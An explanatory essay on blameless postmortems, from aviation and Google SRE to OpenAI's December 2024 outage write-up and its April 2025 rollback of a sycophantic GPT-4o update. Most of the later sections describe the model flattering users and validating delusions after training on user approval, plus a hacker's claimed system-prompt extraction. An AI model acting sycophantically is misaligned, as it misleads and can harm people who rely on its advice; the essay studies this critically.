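# Blameless postmortems and public incident write-ups by AI developers

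## The blameless postmortem and how it reached AI companies

A postmortem is a written analysis of an incident that covers what happened, its effects and causes, how people responded and what they will change. In a blameless postmortem, the writers assume that the people involved acted reasonably given what they knew at the time, and look for causes in systems and procedures, such as a missing alarm or a tool that made the wrong action easy. The practice comes from aviation and medicine. Engineers at internet companies later adopted it, and AI developers, whose models run on the same kind of infrastructure, now publish postmortems too. Since 2023 these have covered outages, models that gave worse answers or behaved in unwanted ways, and intrusions.

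### Aviation and medicine

In *Aviation Safety Reporting System*, Hooey (2021) traces the NASA programme she directs to a crash in December 1974. TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Investigators then learned of a near miss several weeks earlier. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood an identical clearance from air traffic control and only just cleared the same mountaintop. The crew told United, which warned its own pilots but had no channel for passing the warning to TWA.

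A national reporting system was the obvious remedy. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), as the regulator, was the obvious agency to run it, but it could also take away the licence of a pilot who reported a mistake. According to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, the airline pilots' union told the FAA that any such system would need someone else to receive the reports. NASA took on that role. James Dow, then the FAA's deputy administrator, insisted throughout a bureaucratic battle on strong immunity for people who came forward, and the two agencies founded the Aviation Safety Reporting System in April 1976. The FAA funds the system, grants limited immunity to those who report, and describes it as voluntary, confidential and non-punitive. NASA has collected more than 2 million reports since then, according to its *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*.

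NASA's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems* explains the reasoning behind the design. You can find out why people did what they did by asking them, and they will generally answer if their names stay confidential and nobody can use the answer to discipline or sue them.

The aviation system separates the people who hear an account from those who can punish the person giving it. A company that investigates itself can't do this, because the employer who hears the account can also fire the person who gives it. Everyone in the office also knows who ran the command. A blameless postmortem therefore has to rely on custom to protect employees from punishment, which partly explains why its advocates talk so much about culture.

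James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, set out the underlying theory for doctors in *Human error* (Reason, 2000), which contrasted two ways of explaining a mishap. The "person approach" attributes it to forgetfulness, carelessness or recklessness in the people most directly involved, and the usual remedies are retraining, discipline and shaming. The "system approach" treats human error as expected and focuses on why the defences failed. Reason acknowledged that the person approach is attractive because blaming someone is emotionally satisfying and legally convenient, and it suits managers who would like to keep the institution out of the matter.

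Reason pictures the alternative as a stack of Swiss cheese slices. Each slice is a layer of defence, such as an alarm, a trained nurse or a checklist, and has holes that keep opening, closing and moving. An accident happens when the holes in many layers briefly line up. Some holes come from *active failures*, the slips and violations of people in direct contact with the patient or machine. Others come from *latent conditions*, such as understaffing, untrustworthy alarms or unworkable procedures, which designers and managers built into the system, perhaps years before. At Chernobyl the operators switched off successive safety systems, and a follower of the person approach would look no further. Reason wanted to know the history behind the act, partly because slips are hard to predict, whereas an organisation can find and fix a latent condition before anything goes wrong.

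Reason thought some unsafe acts were egregious, and he did not propose to abolish blame. He cited a finding from aircraft maintenance that about 90% of quality lapses were blameless, which leaves about 10% that were not. He called for a *just culture*, in which people agree on which acts are blameless and which are blameworthy, so that those whose acts were blameless can speak freely. According to Psych Safety's *Just Culture*, the term goes back to a 1997 book by Reason, and David Marx then extended it to healthcare.

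In *Just culture*, the safety researcher Sidney Dekker (2008) attacked the idea of a line between acceptable and culpable acts. He argued that every proposal for a just culture assumes that culpability lies in the act itself, where an impartial observer could find it. In his view, people construct culpability when they choose the language to describe an incident. An engineer's deletion of a live database is a slip in the language of interface design and negligence in the language of an employment tribunal. If that's right, where to draw the line matters less than who gets to draw it. In *A new Just Culture algorithm*, Dekker advises starting by asking what is responsible for an accident, not who.

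He also complained, in an interview with AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare research and quality, that American organisations typically treat just culture as a way to hold employees accountable without cutting off safety information. Dekker's book *Just Culture* describes a kind of accountability in which people must pay an account, like a debt. Dekker favours a kind closer to the everyday sense of giving an account, which is the sense software engineers picked up.

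### The argument from fear

*Learning from Failure at Etsy* brought these ideas to software. John Allspaw wrote the essay in 2012 for the engineering blog of Etsy, an online marketplace, and later reposted it on Kitchen Soap. He drew openly on Dekker. The essay centers on a cycle that begins when an engineer contributes to a failure and the company punishes, shames or retrains them. Engineers then trust managers less, stop volunteering details and start protecting themselves. Managers know less about how people really do the work, so latent conditions stay hidden, errors become more likely, and the cycle repeats with another engineer.

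Software postmortems, like surgical ones, need candid accounts from the people involved. A log records the command and the time, but not what the engineer expected the command to do or which dashboard had made the service look healthy a minute earlier. Allspaw wanted postmortems to include engineers' expectations and assumptions as well as their actions and the effects they observed. He reasoned that the action must have made sense to the person at the time, or they would not have taken it, and that another engineer will do the same thing until the company learns why it made sense.

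Fear of punishment might make people careful, so the case against punishment also has to address deterrence. Allspaw answered with a remark by the safety theorist Erik Hollnagel that accidents happen not because people gamble and lose, but because they believe that the bad outcome is impossible, that it has no connection with what they are doing, or that the result they want is well worth the risk. Deterrence can't work in the first two situations, because people don't see a danger to weigh. The third looks much like a gamble, though, and a threat of punishment could change how someone weighs it. The case against punishment is therefore strongest for mistakes made in ignorance and weaker for shortcuts that people take knowingly.

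Allspaw denied that his engineers got "off the hook". They owed the company a full account and usually helped to design the fix, since they were the experts on their own error. It is harder to say whether this answer can satisfy anyone outside the company, a question raised by xAI's explanations of its chatbot Grok. Allspaw's essay also contained no practical guidance, as he conceded when Etsy (2016) published a guide for the people who run postmortem meetings.

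Early evidence for the argument came from hospitals, more or less by accident. Amy Edmondson wanted to know whether better-run hospital teams made fewer drug errors. Her 1996 paper, which Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* summarises, covered eight units picked at random from two urban teaching hospitals. For six months, trained investigators looked for drug errors by reading patients' charts and visiting the units every day, and by collecting confidential written reports. Edmondson separately surveyed 289 nurses, physicians and pharmacists about leadership and working relationships, and 159 responded. Another researcher, who had seen neither the error counts nor the survey, observed and interviewed staff in each unit, then ranked the units by how openly people discussed mistakes.

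Units with better ratings had more detected errors, the opposite of the expected result. Detected errors ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient days. The error rate had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the nurse manager's coaching and 0.76 with the unit's perceived performance (1 would mean that two orderings match perfectly, 0 that they are unrelated).

Edmondson's explanation was that an error count depends on both how many errors people make and how willing they are to report them. Among errors that investigators knew of only because somebody had volunteered them, the correlation with coaching was 0.79. Among those that chart review also found, it was 0.31, which is not statistically significant. Chart review can find errors whether or not anyone reports them, so the second correlation should also have been high if good managers really produced more mistakes. The observer's blind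 ranking also matched the error rates closely, with one unit out of place. Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* quotes a nurse in one of the punitive units, who said she "was made to feel like a two-year-old who had been bad".

Edmondson wrote that actual and detected errors are inextricably confounded in data like hers, so the study can't show that open units made fewer mistakes. It covered only eight units and did not assign managers to them at random. The survey's most direct measures of the mechanism were also among its weaker ones. A score for willingness to report correlated with detected errors at 0.55, and an item on whether the unit holds mistakes against people at 0.44, but neither correlation was statistically significant. The study also involved no postmortems. It supports one link in Allspaw's loop, from a frightening boss to silence, but the link from candour to safety remains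 a reasonable guess.

### The parts of a postmortem

Engineers at Google turned the idea into a procedure. Site reliability engineering (SRE), a discipline named at Google, is the practice of running large services with software engineering methods. *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter of Google's book on SRE, cites Allspaw and credits healthcare and avionics with the original blameless culture. It also goes further than Reason, who distinguished blameless from blameworthy acts. At Google, the people writing a blameless postmortem *assume* that everyone had good intentions and did the right thing with the information they had. This assumption may be false in a given case, but it keeps the writers looking for causes they can fix.

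Teams at Google decide in advance which incidents call for a postmortem. The usual triggers are user-visible downtime or degradation beyond a certain threshold, any data loss, emergency intervention by the on-call engineer, slow resolution, and a monitoring failure, which usually means someone noticed the problem before an alarm went off.

Google's *Example Postmortem* shows what the finished document looks like, using a serious format for a joke incident. Somebody discovers a new Shakespeare sonnet in the glove compartment of a DeLorean, traffic to a Shakespeare search engine rises 88-fold, and the service goes down for 66 minutes.

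The *trigger* is the event that set off the incident, here the sudden traffic that activated a dormant bug. Separating it from the causes matters because the trigger is often harmless in itself, like the discovery of a sonnet, which nobody could have prevented.

The *timeline* records, minute by minute, when the trouble began, who noticed, what they tried and what happened. In the sample, the search engine starts to fail at 14:54, an engineer declares an incident at 15:01, and the team has the outage under control at 15:36. Blamelessness is hardest to maintain in this part, because a precise record of actions also shows who did what. Nearly every entry about a human action includes a name, but the 15:34 entry notes an order-of-magnitude error in a whiteboard calculation without naming who made it, though a colleague could guess from the entry for 15:21.

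*Impact* means the effect on users and revenue, in numbers: an estimated 1.21 billion lost queries, and no lost revenue.

Under *contributing factors*, or "root causes" in Google's template, the writers explain why the trigger did so much damage. The new sonnet contained a word that Shakespeare had never used before, so it was missing from the index. Every search for a missing word leaked a little of a limited resource. Such searches were normally so rare that nobody noticed the leak, but now so many people were searching for the same word that servers crashed faster than they could restart. Neither the leak nor the load would have been enough alone, which is why many engineers prefer to speak of several contributing factors rather than a single root cause. The sample also has a section on where the team got lucky, which covers near misses.

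The *action items*, the specific changes the team promises to make, come last. The sample lists nine, each with a type (such as preventing a recurrence or limiting the damage) and a named owner. Five have tracking numbers.

Google's follow-up book also has a chapter called *Postmortem Culture*, which describes a real incident. Engineers were retiring a rack of servers and had already wiped its disks when a later step failed, so they ran the process again. This time the list of machines to wipe came back empty, and a bug made the software treat an empty list as "no filter". Within minutes it had erased all of Google's machines of that class worldwide. Users noticed only slightly slower service, but reinstalling the machines took two days.

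Google then compares two postmortems of the incident. The bad one holds a single engineer solely responsible, mentions "careless ignorance", and has only one preventive action item, which is to make humans less error-prone. The good one has action items with owners, priorities and a verifiable end state, such as an alert when more than a set share of machines disappears. Google says those changes greatly reduced the damage from a similar fault three years later, but this is a single case that the company assessed itself. Its engineers also say "with confidence" that postmortems have given them fewer outages, but they offer no figures.

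### OpenAI's outage of 11 December 2024

By 2024, companies that others depend on commonly published such analyses. *Quick takes on the recent OpenAI public incident write-up* (2024), from a reliability engineer's blog, Surfing Complexity, compares an account by OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, with earlier ones from Cloudflare, Slack, Facebook and the telecoms company Rogers. AI developers sell access to models much as cloud companies sell computing, to customers who build products on top, and they adopted the cloud companies' practice of keeping a public status page and publishing a written explanation after a serious incident. OpenAI published its account within two days of the incident, and Willison (2024) linked to it on 13 December in *OpenAI's postmortem for API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues*.

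OpenAI calls its *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024) a post-mortem, and the document's headings (impact, root cause, remediation, timeline, prevention) match those in Google's template almost one for one.

OpenAI runs its models on hundreds of clusters of computers, which it manages with a system called Kubernetes. Each cluster has a *control plane*, which administers it, and a *data plane*, which answers users. On 11 December engineers rolled out a new telemetry service, software that collects measurements, to get a better view of the control planes. Its configuration made every machine in a cluster send the control plane requests that took a lot of work to process, and each request took more work in a larger cluster. If the work per request grew in proportion to cluster size, a cluster ten times as large put a hundred times the load on its control plane. The engineers had tried the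 change on a test cluster the day before and seen nothing wrong, perhaps because that cluster was too small for the load to cause problems.

A data plane should keep running when its control plane fails, but OpenAI's relied on the control plane for DNS, the directory that programs in a cluster use to turn one another's names into network addresses. Each machine kept a temporary copy of the addresses, so everything seemed fine at first and the rollout continued. Over about 20 minutes the copies expired, and the services could no longer find one another.

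Alarms went off at 3:13 PM Pacific time, and engineers knew the cause by 3:16, when customers were first affected. The last clusters didn't recover until 7:38, more than four hours later, because removing the telemetry service required access to the control planes it had overwhelmed. Engineers tried shrinking the clusters, blocking new administrative requests, and adding capacity to the control planes all at once, and eventually regained enough control to remove the service.

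OpenAI names a single root cause, the telemetry configuration, but also describes several failures that interacted: tests missed the load, cached addresses hid the damage, and a fault locked out the people trying to repair it. The engineer at Surfing Complexity found these interactions the most instructive part, along with the irony that the change was meant to improve reliability. He also cautioned that the three rescue attempts, though they worked, could each have made matters worse, and that hindsight makes them look safer than they were.

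David Mauskop, an engineer at the hosting company Render, had seen similar failures. In *Breaking down OpenAI's outage*, Mauskop (2024) called OpenAI's account excellent and suggested that a couple of lines of configuration could have made the outage much less severe if OpenAI's setup resembled Render's. The post is also marketing for Render, but it's a fair example of how publishing a write-up can bring in outside suggestions that an internal review might not.

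OpenAI's narrative puts the deployment of the service at 3:12 PM, but its timeline has the change reaching the clusters between 2:51 and 3:20. If the timeline is right, the rollout continued for four minutes after engineers had identified the cause, and OpenAI doesn't explain why.

### The internal document and the public one

At Google, a team shows its draft postmortem to senior engineers, who check whether the analysis goes deep enough and whether the fixes have the right priority. The finished version goes into a repository for colleagues on other teams, who may have to prevent the same problem from happening again. A public write-up has other readers, including customers deciding whether to stay, journalists, competitors and possibly a plaintiff's lawyer. (Legal privilege, which can keep parts of an investigation confidential, is covered with the ChatGPT data exposure of 2023.) Google's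 engineers recommend sharing postmortems widely, perhaps even with customers, partly because an honest one helps in "restoring shaken trust", which is a legitimate purpose but a different one from learning.

OpenAI's text serves both purposes. Near the top, it rules out a security incident and a recent launch as causes, which customers would need to know but colleagues would not. It then lists five preventive measures and ends with an apology. The measures are more careful phased rollouts, tests that deliberately break things, emergency access to the control plane, looser coupling between the two planes, and faster recovery. They are incomplete by the standard of Google's template because none has an owner or a date, though the internal version may well have had both. A customer who returned to the text six months later could not tell from it which measures OpenAI had carried out. Leaving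 out employees' names is ordinary courtesy, but leaving out dates protects the company from readers who would check whether it had followed through.

Blamelessness works differently when a company publishes its postmortem. OpenAI wrote that "no precautions were taken to assess" the load that caused its outage. Within a company, a sentence that doesn't say who was responsible shields an engineer from colleagues. In public, it also shields the company from its customers, who can't tell whether somebody skipped a required check or OpenAI had never required one. OpenAI was blunt elsewhere, admitting that it still had no guaranteed way to reach an overloaded control plane. Cloud companies can be just as frank. Willison quotes Google Cloud's report on its June 2025 outage, in which the company conceded that the faulty change lacked proper error handling.

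Companies also choose which incidents to write up, so an outside reader faces the same problem Edmondson did. If one developer has published ten postmortems and another has published two, the reader can't tell from the count whether the first had more failures or is more willing to talk about them.

### What an availability target leaves out

An availability target is the share of time, or of requests, for which a service is supposed to work. OpenAI's account mentions no such figure, but a target of 99.9% over a 30-day month, for example, would allow 43.2 minutes of failure, which is 0.1% of the month's 43,200 minutes. Google's engineers call the permitted failure an *error budget*. A team that has used up its budget stops releasing changes for a while. One of the nine action items in the Shakespeare sample is a production freeze of about a month because the error budget was used up.

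OpenAI's outage lasted 262 minutes for the API, the interface through which developers use its models, and 225 minutes for ChatGPT. That is about 6.1 and 5.2 times the monthly allowance. These figures overstate the disruption because they count every minute before full recovery as a total failure, though the service was partly working for some of that time. Measured only to the point OpenAI called substantial recovery, the outage lasted 140 minutes for the API and 149 for ChatGPT, each more than three times the allowance. If all 262 minutes are counted, that afternoon's outage alone limits the API's availability for the month to at most about 99.4%.

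All of this depends on what counts as a failure. In the Shakespeare sample, failures are HTTP 500s, the code a web server returns when it cannot handle a request. Software can count those without judging the content of any reply. But when a language model promptly gives a fluent but bad answer, the server returns the code for success. Suppose a service handles a million requests in a month against a target of 99.9%, which allows a thousand failures. If a faulty update makes 200,000 of the model's replies noticeably worse but they all arrive on time, the service still records zero failures and 100% availability, and its error budget is untouched.

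The problem affects detection as well as record-keeping, because the same codes trigger the alarms. In the sample, the on-call engineer is paged when the rate of HTTP 500s rises. No code indicates that a model's answers have become more flattering or less accurate, so someone has to define "worse" and check for it through evaluations (tests of a model's ability or behaviour) or user feedback. Google's criteria for writing a postmortem cover such a fault mostly through the last one, a monitoring failure, in which a person notices the problem before any alarm does.

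## OpenAI's rollback of the sycophantic GPT-4o update, 2025

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, the default model for most ChatGPT users, made it sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them at the expense of the truth or their own interests. Error codes could not record the failure. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published two accounts of what had gone wrong.

### From rollout to rollback

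According to OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), engineers began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on X that the company had improved GPT-4o's intelligence and personality. Users started complaining right away. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report the exchange in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation for which they interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

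OpenAI monitored usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday 27 April it could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night engineers changed the *system prompt*, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. Because a new prompt takes effect without retraining, this change could reduce the flattery while they prepared a full rollback to an earlier version. The rollback began on Monday 28 April and took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to avoid destabilising the service. On Tuesday Altman wrote that it was complete for free users and that he hoped to finish it for paying users later that day, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*. OpenAI published its first, short account that day, 29 April, and the longer one on Friday 2 May.

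### What the second post added

OpenAI's short post *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* explains the problem in two sentences. The company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time, so the model drifted towards answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". Most of the rest of the post covers remedies and new features, such as a choice of personalities. OpenAI also said that a single default couldn't capture every preference of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week.

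The update was defective by OpenAI's own written standard, though that remark makes the episode sound partly like a matter of taste. The company's *Model Spec*, which describes how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, pointed this out to Fortune (2025) the day before the rollback. He found it concerning that the company had trained and deployed a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones it wanted.

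The programmer Simon Willison had criticised the first post as "relatively thin". He was delighted with the second, writing in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that it reminded him of "a good outage postmortem" (Willison, 2025). Unlike in the first post, OpenAI described how it trains and tests updates, which parts of this one might have combined badly, and what its testers had noticed before launch, and admitted that it had weighed their doubts and launched anyway.

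OpenAI has still not published an impact section for the GPT-4o update. Its account of its December 2024 outage gave start and end times for each product, but the company has given no estimate of how many people received sycophantic answers from the update, or how much more sycophantic those answers were. It had no established measure for making such an estimate.

The two posts also seem inconsistent about how OpenAI had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In the first, OpenAI wrote that it ordinarily used them to shape its models. In the second, it wrote that the April update had "introduced an additional reward signal" based on them. Willison was surprised that this seemed to be the first such use, since OpenAI had been collecting the data for a couple of years. OpenAI may have previously used the ratings in some other way, but it didn't explain.

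### How the reward signals combined

OpenAI starts with a base model trained on a large body of text. It then trains the model to imitate good answers written by people or other models. Next, it uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt and the training system scores them, then adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

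The score that determines what the model learns is a weighted total of several *reward signals*. One might measure whether an answer is correct, another whether it is safe, and another whether users like it. The weights matter because these signals can conflict.

In an invented example, someone asks ChatGPT whether to put their savings into a cereal café. The candid answer is that the café will probably lose money, and the flattering answer is that the plan is bold. The primary reward signal is 0.8 for the candid answer and 0.5 for the flattering one. A new signal, trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, is 0.4 for the candid answer and 0.9 for the flattering one. The table shows the total scores as the new signal's share of the weight increases.

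| Weight of the new signal | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 20% | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| 40% | 0.64 | 0.66 |

With the new signal at 40% of the weight, the candid answer scores 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.64 and the flattering one scores 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.66, so training now favours flattery. The primary signal still scores the candid answer higher by the same margin, but it counts for less of the total. The flattering answer scores higher once the new signal exceeds 37.5% of the weight.

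Using the same numbers, suppose two teams each propose a change that shifts 20 percentage points of weight towards user approval. Each change looks harmless when tested alone, because the candid answer still wins comfortably, by 0.14. But if OpenAI ships both changes, the flattering answer wins.

The April update combined several candidate improvements, including better use of user feedback, memory (which lets ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations) and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The company did not publish any weights or scores. User ratings probably amplified the effect because they can favour agreeable answers. Users judge an answer when they read it, before they can see the results of following its advice.

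This explanation is plausible, but OpenAI called it an "early assessment". A direct test would be to train the same update without the thumbs signal and see whether the flattery went away, but the company reported no such experiment. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Hill and Valentino-DeVries are more definite, writing that the teams investigating the update traced the flattery to training that gave too much weight to exchanges users liked.

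The system prompt was another possible cause of the flattery. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted it during the update and again after the rollback, and Fortune reported that he had found differences between the two versions that could have produced the behavior. OpenAI discussed the system prompt as part of the Sunday-night fix but did not say whether the old wording had contributed to the problem.

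The risk of training models on human approval was already known by 2025. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the episode cites a 2023 study by the AI developer Anthropic, in which models trained to predict human preferences often favoured well-written sycophantic answers over more accurate ones that contradicted the user.

### Why the review missed it

OpenAI ran four kinds of checks before a launch. *Offline evaluations* tested the new model on fixed sets of questions covering areas such as maths, coding and personality. *Safety evaluations* could block a launch, but they mostly covered malicious users seeking harmful help, along with some high-stakes topics such as suicide and health. In *A/B tests*, OpenAI gave a small number of users the new version and compared their ratings and behaviour with those of users on the old one. In-house experts also talked to the model, which the company informally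 calls "vibe checks".

None of the formal evaluations in the launch process measured sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but had not made that research part of the process. It used its tests for hallucination and deception mainly to track progress, and a bad result would not by itself have stopped a release. A model could therefore pass even if it talked someone into a foolish decision, since the user isn't malicious and the answer may not involve a listed danger.

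The A/B test had a different weakness because it relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Training a model partly to earn thumbs-up ratings tends to raise those ratings whether or not its answers improve. The test could show that the training had worked, but it was a poor check on whether OpenAI had trained for the right thing. In Reason's terms, two layers of defence had the same hole, because both depended on what users liked at the time.

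Only the experts noticed anything wrong. Some said the model "felt" slightly off, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style, but according to OpenAI they did not explicitly flag sycophancy. The offline evaluations and the A/B test had both given good results. Willison thought the biggest mistake was trusting those results over the experts' "vibe checks".

The sycophancy test that OpenAI lacked was feasible to build. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic had developed one in 2022. After the rollback, an independent developer, Tim Duffy, built a benchmark called syco-bench, which VentureBeat covered while the backlash was still in the news. OpenAI already had a written rule against sycophancy and a team thinking about it, but its launch process had no step to measure whether a model followed the rule.

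### "The wrong call"

OpenAI said it had to decide whether some experts' subjective feeling about the update was enough reason to hold it back when it had done well in testing. The company launched the update because users in the trial had responded well, a decision it later described as "the wrong call."

The post doesn't say who made the decision, which is correct by the standards of a blameless postmortem. OpenAI also explained why the decision had made sense at the time, as Allspaw asked engineers at Etsy to do. Publishing a name would have exposed one employee to a lot of abuse without helping other developers learn how to test a model.

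OpenAI also didn't say which role was responsible for the decision, whether the experts could formally object, or what would have been enough to stop the launch. It didn't say how often its experts feel that an update is a bit off, either. If they feel this about every second update and are usually wrong, overruling them was reasonable, and the remedy is a better test. Overruling them is much harder to defend if they rarely object. Without knowing how often they object and how often they are right, readers can't judge whether the decision was bad or was reasonable but turned out badly.

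Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported some details that OpenAI left out. Engineers had made many versions of the update. Four employees told them that users preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, ran the vibe check. A member of that team said HH had felt off because it did too much to keep conversations going and validated the user in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. The reporters concluded that OpenAI gave performance metrics more weight than the vibe check.

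This seems to conflict with OpenAI's statement that hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. Both could be literally true if the team discussed the problem on Slack but never recorded it in the formal review. In that case, a useful postmortem would explain why a concern that several people shared didn't formally count in the launch decision.

The reporters also describe the pressure on whoever made the decision. By April, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure of success at the company, which suggests why a version that brought people back would have been attractive. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update, but the article doesn't identify him or anyone else as the person who made the final decision. OpenAI's post lists "usage patterns" among the things an A/B test measures and says users liked the new model, but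 it doesn't mention the company's interest in their coming back.

On this evidence, OpenAI followed blameless practice by not naming the person who made the decision, but it was vague in leaving out the incentive. A blameless analysis should describe conditions such as a company-wide goal that rewards return visits, and omitting that goal protected the company more than any employee. The newspaper's version also warrants some caution. Several of its sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs, and they were recalling events months later, after the update had become notorious.

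### The version that OpenAI restored

OpenAI wrote in both posts that users were back on an earlier version with more balanced behaviour. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this version, known internally as GG, dated from late March and was also sycophantic. Altman had acknowledged this on X, where he wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot "too sycophant-y and annoying". OpenAI didn't want to go further back because GG was better than its predecessors at maths, science and coding.

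OpenAI returned to an earlier version of GPT-4o that was less sycophantic than the update but still somewhat sycophantic, whereas engineers who roll back a faulty server update normally return to a version known to work. OpenAI did not mention this compromise in either of its posts about the incident.

Where the timeline begins has a similar effect. OpenAI's chronology starts on 24 April, which makes the incident five days long. Hill and Valentino-DeVries start in March, when Altman and other leaders received many puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked a few lieutenants to look into it. At the time, OpenAI's investigations team was looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but was not searching conversations for signs of psychological distress. If the incident began in March, the April update was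 part of a longer problem that rolling it back could not have ended.

At the end of its second post about the rollback, OpenAI wrote that people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it hadn't seen as much even a year earlier, and that this had not been a primary focus. Gretchen Krueger, a former OpenAI policy researcher, had tested around 2020 how the company's technology handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found it sometimes gave disturbingly detailed guidance. She told the Times that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Such use may well have grown in a year, as OpenAI said, but some of its staff had recognised the danger well before then.

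### What happened to the promises

The second post contains six promised changes to OpenAI's process:

- Approve each model's behaviour explicitly before launch, and treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as grounds for stopping it, even when A/B results look good.
- Add an opt-in "alpha" phase, in some cases, for users who want to give feedback before a release.
- Give more weight to spot checks and hands-on testing.
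- Improve the offline evaluations and A/B tests.
- Test more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec.
- Announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

Separately, the company wrote that it was adding sycophancy evaluations to the launch process. None of these promises has an owner or a deadline, and some are too loose to break. OpenAI could skip the alpha phase every time and still keep its promise to run one "in some cases". The first promise is the most important because it reverses the reasoning that led to the April launch, but OpenAI would keep or break it in internal meetings, where outsiders can't see. The last is the easiest to check from outside, since an update whose release notes list no limitations would break it. Willison was pleased that OpenAI might finally publish proper release notes.

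The best evidence that OpenAI followed through is its later changes to the model. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI mainly concluded that it urgently needed sycophancy tests and had to speed up work already under way. In August 2025 the company replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model. GPT-5 was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. An October update was meant to help the model recognise users in distress.

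Some outside testing supports the claim of improvement. The children's advocacy group Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford compared the two models and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, although it couldn't detect harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. An MIT laboratory that had previously worked with OpenAI also found GPT-5 significantly better in simulated mental health crises, but still weak at responding to people who felt addicted to chatbots. These tests covered crises more than everyday flattery, so they are only indirect evidence about cases like the soggy cereal café.

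OpenAI also let users choose between personalities, as it had mentioned in the first post, with options such as "candid", "quirky" and "friendly". It is debatable how much this helps, since someone who enjoys flattery can pick the friendlier setting. The Times investigation doesn't cover the other promises, including the new approval step, the alpha phase and the release notes.

The commercial pressure remained. Some users found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend. In October, according to four employees, Turley declared a "Code Orange" to all staff, telling them that OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen and that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. The goal doesn't break any promise OpenAI made in May, but the next tester who thinks a popular model feels off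 will again be objecting to a model that could help the company meet its usage goals.

### The posts in court

On 26 August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that spring, sued OpenAI. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) describes the suit as the first of its kind against the company. Seven more followed in early November, alleging that OpenAI had knowingly released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic (Fortune, 2025). IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* cites one legal team's count of at least 18 related cases over deaths and serious injuries, consolidated in California's state courts by June 2026.

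The plaintiffs generally argue that sycophancy was part of the design from the start. Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* for the Raine family alleges that OpenAI deliberately built in features, including "heightened sycophancy", to foster psychological dependency, and it denies that the death resulted from a glitch. OpenAI's two posts suggest instead that the sycophancy was an unintended side effect of one update, but other plaintiffs have still quoted them.

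Lawyers for Allan Brooks, who says ChatGPT drew him into weeks of delusion, quote both OpenAI posts in Tech Justice Law's *A.Brooks AMENDED OpenAI Complaint* (2025). They present the first post's line about "overly supportive but disingenuous" answers as an admission. They use the second post's explanation of the reward signals as evidence that OpenAI had deliberately tuned the model for user satisfaction at the expense of safety and accuracy. Their quotation leaves out the words "we believe", which OpenAI had used to mark the explanation as its best guess.

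Two complaints from June 2026 use the first post in the same way. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) concerns a man with bipolar disorder who survived a suicide attempt after ChatGPT had encouraged his belief that he was Jesus Christ. Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) concerns a young woman who died by suicide. In both, the lawyers assert that OpenAI "knew exactly what it was doing", then immediately quote the company's statement that it "did not fully account for" how people's interactions with ChatGPT change. The pairing is odd because OpenAI's statement is an admission of carelessness, which may support a claim of negligence but does little to show intent. The complaints also omit the words "this update", which limited OpenAI's original sentence to a single update.

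The limitation matters because OpenAI can point to the dates and reply that it was apologising for a version of the model that played no part in these cases. The sycophantic update was live from 24 April until about 29 April 2025. Lines attempted suicide on 28 March and Raine died on 11 April, both before the update. Brooks was confronting ChatGPT about three weeks of delusion on 24 May, and Carrier died on 2 July, both well after the rollback.

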